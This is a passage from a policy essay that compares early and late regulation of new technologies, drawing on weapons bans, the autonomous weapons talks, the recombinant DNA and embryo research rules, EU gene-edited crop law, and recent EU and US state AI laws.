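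The five governments that left had already given up their mines and knew what mines did to civilians, and still left when they thought they might need them. Late rules can therefore be hard to sustain too. But most members are far from Russia and have stayed, which supports Percy and Renic's view that weapons rules seldom disappear altogether.

### Usefulness and the selection problem

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) surveys attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. It identifies six qualities that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate: its effectiveness, novelty, deployment, compatibility with existing medical care, disruptiveness and notoriety.

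Weapons that armies have already built into their operations tend to be harder to regulate, which supports the claim that a late start constrains the rules. The record for new weapons is mixed. States tried to regulate aerial bombing when it was new, but resisted limits on the submarine. Making rules early may avoid the resistance that comes with deployment, but it doesn't guarantee that states will accept them.

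Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and another legal scholar, Rebecca Crootof, agree that effectiveness is probably the most important factor, and reach the same conclusion themselves. They write that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians and its potential to upset the political order. Most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective, though Scharre and Lamberth warn against treating this as a law of nature. Crootof adds that an existing rule can make later ones more likely to succeed, unless new technology makes the weapon more useful, which is what happened with the balloon ban.

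A weapon's military value can affect both when it is banned and whether the ban lasts, which makes it hard to learn about timing from these cases. Suppose that a ban, whenever governments adopt it, lasts 80 per cent of the time if the weapon has little military value and 10 per cent of the time if it has a lot. Suppose also that eight in ten early bans concern weapons of little value, because governments will not give up a promising weapon in advance, while only two in ten late bans do, because armies seldom deploy useless weapons widely. Then 66 per cent of early bans will last, compared with 24 per cent of late ones, even though timing has no effect.

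The table lists the main cases. Its judgements of military value are rough and describe how the governments that mattered saw the weapon around the time of the rule.

| Weapon and rule | Use before the rule | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Little | Some | Lasted for bullets fired at people |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Very little | Unclear, then high | Lapsed before the first aeroplane raid |
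| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Low | Has lasted |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Limited | High for Britain, low for others | Has largely lasted |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Wide | Low for most armies | Declared stocks destroyed, some violations |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Wide | Moderate | Large stocks destroyed, major powers outside, five withdrawals |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Wide | High for major powers | Members' stocks destroyed, major powers outside, one withdrawal |

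How well the rules worked is more closely related to the weapons' military value than to when the rules were made. The balloon ban, the only early rule on a weapon that soon proved very useful, failed. Among the late rules, the one on chemical weapons, which most armies no longer wanted, has done better than the two on weapons that some armies still valued. Seven cases cannot prove this pattern, especially since it is easy to judge a weapon useless after governments have given it up.

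Percy and Renic add that a weapon that promises to be very useful can attract support for a ban from states that expect a rival to gain more from it. Britain wanted to restrict bombing in 1907 for this reason, and its rivals wanted to ban British bullets. Forecasts of military value are also often wrong. An early rule may therefore have a chance while governments disagree about who would benefit, though support will probably weaken once they find out.

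### Whether states can keep the rule

A government may want to honour a rule but be unable to. Between the world wars, states agreed that a submarine should not sink a merchant ship until the crew and passengers were safe. But a submarine has no room for them, and it is easy to sink while it waits on the surface. Scharre and Lamberth note that states at first showed restraint with both submarines and bombers, but abandoned it once the practical difficulties became clear in wartime. The drafters of the submarine rule had misunderstood how navies would use the weapon, so they wrote a rule that navies could not keep following.

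Simple rules work better, in their view. A rule of "no gas" is easy to understand, and each side can tell whether the other has broken it. A rule limiting how much gas an army may use, or against which targets, would have invited argument and then escalation. They also find that an agreement is easier to keep when only a few states need to cooperate.

Each side also needs some assurance that the other is complying, but inspections may reveal weaknesses in the inspected country's forces. The amount of checking a rule needs depends on the weapon. A state can make chemical weapons in secret, so the 1993 convention relies on declarations and inspections. The laser ban has no inspectors, but intelligence agencies can watch for violations.

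Autonomous weapons are harder to check than either. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval under one version of its software and attack by itself under the next. An inspector who examined the drone would learn little, and an army could change the software the following day. Agreement is also harder because many states could build these weapons, since the parts are cheap and much of the software comes from civilian companies. Some of these companies are in dispute with governments over military use of their AI models.

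### Norms that grow from practice

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Henrik Huelss argue that norms come from the way armed forces design, buy and operate weapons, as well as from treaty negotiations. Engineers decide what a machine will do alone, commanders decide how to train its crew, and over time these choices come to seem normal and appropriate. Few people notice this happening because nobody has proposed a rule or voted on one.

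Air defence is their main example. Missiles and fast aircraft leave little time to react, so since the Cold War armies and navies have used systems such as the American Patriot that detect and track targets, rank them by threat and, in some modes, fire without further instruction. As these systems took over more of the work, their operators' role shrank from choosing targets to supervising a machine, with perhaps a few seconds to object.

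In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An inquiry by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. In both cases a human was formally in control but had little influence in practice.

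Bode and Huelss think this practice lowers the standard before diplomats have set one. Many states want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force. If governments regard a Patriot operator's role as acceptable, a treaty that requires much more human control would condemn equipment they have relied on for decades. For example, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts human-supervised systems that defend a site or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack.

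Bode and Huelss's account extends the baseline premise, because in it existing weapons shape the rule even if nobody asks for an exemption. Those weapons influence what the negotiators mean by control. The account also suggests a limit to Percy and Renic's optimism. Failed negotiations may leave useful language for later law, but armies keep setting precedents in the meantime.

The argument is persuasive about how habits form but less conclusive about how far they spread. Governments may accept automatic air defence simply because it works and no human could react in time. It also usually targets missiles and aircraft in a monitored area of sky, and accepting that does not commit anyone to accepting machines that target people in a town. It is hard to measure how much the older practice influences newer weapons, because the armies with the most experience of automatic defences also have the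 most to gain from further autonomy.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members held informal expert meetings about these weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The talks began decades late if the Patriot counts as autonomous, but early if the term covers only machines that seek out and attack targets across a battlefield.

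Armed forces have already deployed drones that can strike targets independently in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By Percy and Renic's timings, the UN talks on autonomous weapons began in the period before use and have continued into the period of limited use.

They have made some progress on the text. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to draft the elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair worked through successive versions from 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using it to start them, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group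 adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN committee. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreed text, which defines the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

What to do with the text was more contentious. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, then suggested spreading 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

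The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month and ended on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, but left open whether that would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

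Russia's argument has some merit, because every weapon is subject to the general principles of the law of war from the day it appears. However, Watts finds that these principles are too vague and abstract to restrain weapons much. Even their wording is unsettled. A declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which seems to require intent, while the English version of the 1899 rules condemned those "of a nature to cause" it. Such loose principles would leave each army to decide how much human control is enough.

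The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. But the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and one campaigner quoted by ABC News called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". An agreed definition is worth having, and Percy and Renic think later lawmakers use this kind of material. They wrote in 2025 that the attempt at a pre-emptive ban seemed to have failed, but that the work on definitions and human control might still matter if autonomous weapons one day shock the public or disappoint their buyers.

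The consensus rule only partly explains the result. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, at the first of these review conferences. The United States had just cancelled its own laser programme that year and supported the ban. In 2026 it was developing autonomous weapons and opposed a ban on them, as did Russia. Both proposals were early or nearly so, and both had the support of the Red Cross and many governments. The main difference was how much the leading military powers wanted the weapon.

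States that favour a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for mines and cluster munitions. The rules would probably be clearer and stricter, and the treaty might make the weapons less acceptable even among states that stayed out. But the governments now building autonomous weapons would not have to sign. The mine ban did a great deal of good without the major powers because many of the mines that killed civilians belonged to smaller armies willing to give them up. If the United States and Russia stayed out of an autonomous weapons treaty, its members would have far fewer weapons to destroy.

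## Whether early rules fix the wrong assumptions

An early rule can last for decades and still do harm if its writers guessed wrong about the technology. The low-damage premise is that this harm is small compared with what early rules prevent. Biology is a good test of this premise because scientists and governments have several times written rules for techniques that were new or did not yet work, and enough time has passed to see whether they guessed right.

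### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents, and nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying its genes escaped from a laboratory. Biologists also worried that the technique, called recombinant DNA, might make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

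In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg published an open letter asking scientists to put off the most worrying experiments, and most did. The following February about 140 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They proposed letting most of the work resume under containment, which meant secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these proposals into guidelines in June 1976.

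With almost no data on the risks, the drafters had to guess. They assumed, for example, that primate DNA was more dangerous than frog DNA because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people, so they required stricter containment for it. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to meet the requirements. A rival team working with the company Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, a method that needed much less containment, and made the insulin first.

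The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA soon looked too strict. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. From January 1979 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments, and within a few years most common ones needed only ordinary precautions. Molecular biologists wanted looser rules and helped to supply the evidence for them, so that evidence deserves some suspicion. But laboratories have now used these bacteria routinely for more than four decades without the epidemics that people feared.

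NIH could correct its mistake quickly because the guidelines were conditions on research grants, and it could revise them on a committee's advice. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to put the rules into law but passed none. The scientists most burdened by the rules were also the ones NIH consulted.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reviews a long line of criticism of this choice. The critics say the organisers invited mainly technical experts to discuss mainly laboratory safety, which let the developers of a technology decide what counted as a problem and left the public only to react. Berg thought the meeting succeeded because of this narrow focus, which kept it to plausible risks that the participants could do something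 about.

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, opened a hearing on whether to allow the research in the city at all. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that in February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Cambridge went on to become a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the additional rules evidently did not drive the industry away. The episode is good evidence against the charge that Asilomar shut the public out, but weaker evidence against the charge that it narrowed the subject, since the city's rules were also mainly about laboratory safety.

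The focus on containment was least useful for crops, which farmers plant in open fields. When genetically modified food became controversial in the 1990s, many people objected to corporate control of farming or to the lack of labels, and assurances about safety did not satisfy them. In 2000 several of the original organisers attended a meeting on Asilomar's legacy where, according to Blue and Hogan, participants agreed that the model no longer suited new technologies, partly because so many scientists now had commercial interests.

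It is harder to show that Asilomar caused these later troubles, because governments often prefer questions that experts can answer and might have treated genetic engineering as a safety problem anyway. But if the criticism is right, this error was harder to correct than the one about *E. coli*, because experiments can show that a bacterium is harmless but not that a committee left out a question it should have asked.

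### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory. Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and many other countries adopted it. The limit applies sooner if the primitive streak appears first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and once it has formed the embryo can normally no longer split into twins.

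The 14-day limit was a compromise between people who wanted no embryo research and people who wanted a good deal of it. Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

In 1990 scientists could not keep embryos alive for anywhere near 14 days, so the limit barely restricted their research. In 2016 teams in Cambridge, England, and New York reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. BioEdge reported that Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the Cambridge team, saw benefits in a longer limit but opposed any change without a consensus among the public, ethicists and scientists. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, held a workshop on the question. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, concluded that Parliament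 was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation. Such a case is hard to make because some of the best evidence would come from experiments the limit forbids.

Pressure for a change still grew. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, relaxed its rule against growing embryos past 14 days (许, 2026, *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*). It did not name a new limit, and national laws did not change. The UK's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a longer limit in 2024 (Marsden, 2026, *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research*). The government replied in July 2025 that it had "no current plans" for one (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Human Embryo Experiments*). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no time to reform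 the 1990 Act in the current session.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended raising the limit from 14 to 30 days, after an 18-month review that included a public consultation. Researchers could then watch the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Faults in this closure cause conditions such as spina bifida. Anyone who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce it. The council's working group also considered 56 days, but 许 reports that the public was less willing to support that. Parliament has not acted on the recommendation, so the limit is still 14 days.

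The 14-day limit was not obviously a mistake, since nobody has found that Warnock's committee was wrong about the primitive streak. The Bishop of Chelmsford told the Lords that scientists should not go past 14 days because an embryo's becoming a distinct individual still matters morally (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026). In 1990 people who disagreed about embryos could accept the limit because nobody had to give anything up, but researchers now destroy embryos that they could have continued to study.

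Experts also disagree about how much the 14-day limit holds back science. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, thinks scientists have a great deal to learn about how organs form between 14 and 30 days. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, points out in the same piece that scientists once promised cures from embryonic stem cells for many kinds of disease, promises that now look exaggerated. She also wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, since scientists began asking to extend it as soon as it looked likely to restrict them. Her challenge to the scientists is fair, but Parliament has kept the limit in the ten years since.

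The 1990 Act has a clearer gap around embryo models, structures that scientists can now grow from stem cells to imitate an early embryo without any egg or sperm. These models fall outside the existing rules in the UK, so researchers rely on a voluntary code published in 2024. Australia treated them as embryos, which effectively halted the research there, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The council favours separate rules, including a ban on implanting a model in a person or an animal. Legislators had little reason to settle whether such models count as embryos when they wrote the early laws, because nobody could then make anything similar to an embryo by another route.

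### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

A definition caused more trouble in the EU. A 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Companies need a risk assessment and official approval before selling a GMO, and they must label it. The directive therefore regulates a plant based on how it was made.

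The directive also has a grandfather clause for mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then keep the useful plants. Breeders had used this method for decades, and according to the directive's preamble, the law should not cover techniques with a long safety record.

About a decade later, scientists developed CRISPR, a much easier way to change DNA at a chosen point. A plant edited with CRISPR may contain no foreign genes, and its only alteration may be one that could have arisen by chance. A French farmers' union and several other groups wanted tighter control of new plant varieties and brought a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2018 the court ruled that the directive covers the newer techniques, reasoning that gene editing alters organisms in a way that does not occur naturally and so produces GMOs. The directive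 exempts mutagenesis, but the court relied on the preamble to limit that exemption to methods with a long safety record. It reasoned that the newer methods might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would defeat the directive's aim of preventing harm.

This was a reasonable reading of the text, but it had an odd result. Under the directive, a breeder needed approval to make one known change with CRISPR, but not to irradiate seeds and cause hundreds of unknown mutations. In 2001 the method used to make a plant was a fair guide to how far it differed from ordinary plants, but gene editing made it a much worse one.

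Replacing the rule took most of a decade. According to the European Commission's timeline, governments asked for a study in November 2019, and the Commission published it in April 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament and governments then argued over sustainability and patents (IP Helpdesk, *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques*, 2026). They adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July, but gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until it applies on 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

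Regulation under the new law depends mainly on the finished plant. If officials verify that an edited plant is comparable to a conventional one, they will treat it like any other crop. Plants with more complex changes will still need approval and a GMO label. This arrangement also includes a guess about which changes are too small to matter. The EU plans to monitor the economic, environmental and social effects, according to AgroSpectrum's *Innovative new genomic techniques (NGTs) to enhance agricultural sustainability and competitiveness*.

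Nobody can know how many crops breeders would have developed in Europe under a different rule. Only a handful of gene-edited foods have gone on sale in the United States and Japan, where the rules are lighter, which suggests that European shoppers have not missed much so far. But the loss may be larger, because companies anywhere have less reason to develop a crop they cannot easily sell in Europe.

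### Devices for correcting early rules

Lawmakers who know they are guessing can build a correction into the rule. The simplest is an expiry date, after which the rule lapses unless someone renews it. Expiry removes a rule whether or not it was good, as happened with the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons. An expiry date may also fail to remove a rule that has gained supporters. In 1998, when the consumer internet was young, the US Congress barred states from placing new taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, by which time nearly every household benefited from it.

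Scheduled reviews require someone to look at the evidence but leave the decision open. In 2002 Australia banned the cloning of human embryos, even for research, and ordered an independent review of the law within three years. In December 2005 the review recommended allowing scientists to create cloned embryos under licence, while keeping the 14-day limit on embryo development. Parliament agreed a year later, although the bill passed the Senate by only two votes. Without the review, a government probably would not have reopened such a divisive subject so soon. A separate 2002 law limited research to embryos created before 5 April that year, and that restriction expired on schedule in 2005.

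Other scheduled reviews happen late or change nothing. The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. EPA set a standard for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter. It acted because an environmental group in Missouri had sued and a court had set a deadline. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office found that agencies' voluntary reviews led to changes more often than reviews required by law. A duty to review therefore works best when someone outside the agency can enforce it, and even then officials may treat it as a formality.

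Evidence can also trigger a change directly. The safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves work this way, as did, loosely, the EU's exemption for techniques with a long safety record. But the directive did not say how long the record had to be or who would decide when a new technique qualified. A technique that the rules discourage will also be slow to build a record. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, this kind of trigger relies on dependent learning, while the rule limits the use that people would learn from. NIH's guidelines worked better because laboratories could study the bacteria safely under containment, and a standing committee was ready to act on the results.

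Lawmakers can also put the details in regulations, which are easier to change than an act of parliament. Ministers have used regulations to alter several parts of Britain's fertility law, including how long clinics may store embryos, according to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026). Parliament has amended the act itself only once, in 2008. The Lords debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested in June that ministers might be allowed to extend the 14-day limit in the same way.

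That would make the limit easier to correct and easier to erode. 许 reports that Sarah Devaney, who chaired the Nuffield Council's working group, credits the fixed limit with a huge contribution to public trust. People may trust a limit partly because scientists and ministers cannot move it when it becomes inconvenient. The council tries to keep some of that trust by proposing to leave the 30-day maximum in law and let the regulator set lower limits for each project.

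### Who can undo an early mistake

In these cases, governments corrected overly strict early rules faster than they removed many harmful products. NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, and the EU will have taken ten years from the court's ruling to apply new rules for gene-edited crops. The 14-day limit has not changed in the ten years since laboratories came close to it, but people still disagree about whether it should. By comparison, rich countries took 22 years from the first warning to stop making CFCs, and the United States took about 70 years to get rid of leaded petrol. This is a small sample, and the late cases are famous partly because they took so long. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because a government can loosen an early rule without recalling products or replacing equipment, and researchers can start work the next day.

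An early rule can be harder to change politically, because the people who would oppose it may never learn what they have lost. Uber's customers knew what they would lose under the New York mayor's plan, but a couple cannot know that better embryo research might have prevented their miscarriage. Someone else has to argue for them, usually scientists or companies with interests of their own. The molecular biologists of the 1970s were well placed to do so because they sat on the committees that advised NIH. Europe's plant breeders had to persuade governments and a parliament, while organic farmers and campaigners argued for keeping the old rules.

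Delay also does harm that a later correction cannot repair. If a longer limit would have led to a treatment in 2025, extending the limit in 2030 will not help the people who needed the treatment in 2025. This harm resembles the harm from slow drug approval that Peltzman tried to measure, and it is just as easy to overlook.

If early rules are too lax or too narrow, however, the capability they fail to cover goes into use, people come to depend on it, and closing the gap then requires a late rule. This may be happening with embryo models in Britain. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to amend the law while the technology is still new, but the government has put off reforming the act, and laboratories are meanwhile building research programmes around the models.

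## AI rules written after the systems were released

When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Uses such as screening job applicants, scoring loan applications and marking exams counted as high-risk and carried requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, before the Act became law. A chatbot that can write a poem, a job advert or a computer program has no single intended purpose, so the proposal barely covered what soon became the most widely used AI product.

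EU governments were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released. Six days later, on 6 December 2022, they adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that covered these systems but left most of the details for later. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a final version that December. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

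These duties came after chatbots had been released, and they met resistance, though not mainly on behalf of chatbot users. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct. France had Mistral, which had released its first model two months before, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both were young companies that hoped to catch up with American developers. The governments were protecting an industry they hoped to have, rather than the sunk investment and dependent users described in the cost premise.

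### Terms for systems already on sale

The Act gives older general-purpose models more time. A model released after 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, while one already on the market has until August 2027, largely because compliance is harder for an existing model. A developer cannot easily reconstruct records it never kept, and under Commission guidelines it need not retrain an old model where that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The exemption also matters less than it did for power stations, because AI companies replace their main models every few months.

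The terms for high-risk systems are more generous. If a system is on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply, it becomes subject to them only if its maker significantly changes the design. Under the original Act, systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that the exemption belongs to the type and model, so selling a single unit in time is enough. If the duties begin in December, a company that sells one copy of a hiring program in November can go on selling the same program to new customers for years without meeting the duties.

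EU product law normally requires a new unit of an old design to meet the rules in force when it goes on sale, since the Commission's general guide to that law treats each unit as a separate product. The AI Act is less strict. Protecting existing customers cannot explain the difference, because later buyers do not have the program yet. The exemption would save the maker the cost of reworking its design, but it would do the same for a competitor whose product was a month late. This is the best support in the AI Act for the baseline premise.

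The exemption may protect AI systems less than other products, because companies update software often and a significant update ends the exemption. But the exemption also gives companies a reason not to change an old design.

Another of the Act's rules gave systems already on the market only four extra months to comply. It required new systems that generate text, images or sound to put machine-readable marks on their output from 2 August 2026.

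### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Parliament and Council give an administrative reason. The Act sets out what companies must achieve and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies, which missed their deadlines. Many countries were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected.

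Competition with other countries mattered too. In July 2025 more than 40 executives from companies including Airbus and Mistral asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive.

The unfinished standards explain better than entrenchment why the high-risk duties were delayed and the others were not. If entrenchment were the main cause, lawmakers would probably have gone easiest on the products with the most users. But the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025, although the executives had wanted the pause to cover them too. A year later the EU began enforcing the Act, along with a new rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act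 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Entrenchment may still have played a small part, since some of the executives who wanted a pause ran companies that use AI.

Whatever its cause, the delay will entrench more systems, because companies now have sixteen more months to put hiring and credit systems on the market before the duties apply. Any system they launch in that time can stay exempt until they redesign it.

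### What the American state laws added

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York uses the same revenue threshold.

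When these laws passed, the leading developers were already doing much of what the laws require. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google, Meta and xAI followed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did.

| Duty | Voluntary practice before the laws | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
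| Safety framework | Most leading developers had published one | Large developers must publish one, and in California must follow it |
| Report on each new model | Usual, but sometimes late or missing | California requires it by the time of release |
| Risks from internal use | Little regular reporting | California requires summaries for state officials, normally every three months |
| Safety incidents | No routine reporting to governments | California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York allows 72 hours |
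| Whistleblowers | Varied by company | California forbids retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting channel |
| Outside checks | Tests by evaluators the developer chose | Illinois requires an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The first two duties mostly codify existing practice, but making that practice compulsory can still matter. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI took over a month to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. California now requires developers to publish such a report at release and to follow their own frameworks.

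But each developer writes its own framework. It decides which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company that takes in $20 billion.

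The incident reports, the summaries on internal use and the audits go further than common practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits' effect will depend on whether auditors may judge a company's framework or only check that the company followed it. AI auditing also has few settled standards, so in 2028 Illinois could face the same difficulty as the EU.

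Two stronger proposals failed before these laws took their final form. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits from 2026 and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the prohibition and bring the act closer to California's law.

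This seems to fit the baseline premise, since the duties that survived most easily were the ones companies had already accepted. But the laws are late only for the chatbots people already use. They mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and no customer depends on a model's ability to do that. The industry itself, however, was already established and had money and influence. Legislators also had few other tested measures to copy. Companies had already published frameworks and test reports voluntarily without going out of business, which nobody could have shown was possible in 2021.

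The options for regulating AI have sometimes widened with time as well as narrowed. California's governor rejected compulsory audits in 2024, and Illinois adopted them two years later, when AI was much more widely used. This fits Parson's observation that advocates of control often lose the first round or two.

Comparing Europe with the United States does not settle how much timing matters. The EU started earlier, and its duties for general-purpose models are broader and carry heavier fines. But most of the companies that must comply are American, so European lawmakers had less to lose by being strict.

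### Model weights and dependence

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, because anyone who has downloaded the file can run and copy the model without contacting the developer. The developer can stop offering the file, and a court can order websites to remove it, but neither step affects the copies people already have. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Someone posted them publicly about a week later, and they kept circulating after Meta asked websites to take them down.

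People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. The chairmen of two US House committees put the cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, warns that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models.

The chairmen compare this with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment was a threat. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also cite Chinese drones and conclude: "In each case, the warning came early. The response came far too late." People also foresaw the harm from leaded petrol and did not act on it.

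Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen warned that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword gives those figures for the earlier cases and expresses fear that AI will follow the same pattern, but it describes replacing AI models as months of work.

The companies' evidence suggests that most uses need even less time than this. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb uses customised versions of a Chinese model to handle about 80,000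 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and an assistant on that scale would presumably take longer to replace. A software company can often test a rival model the same afternoon, without sending anyone up a mast as a phone company must to change a Huawei radio.

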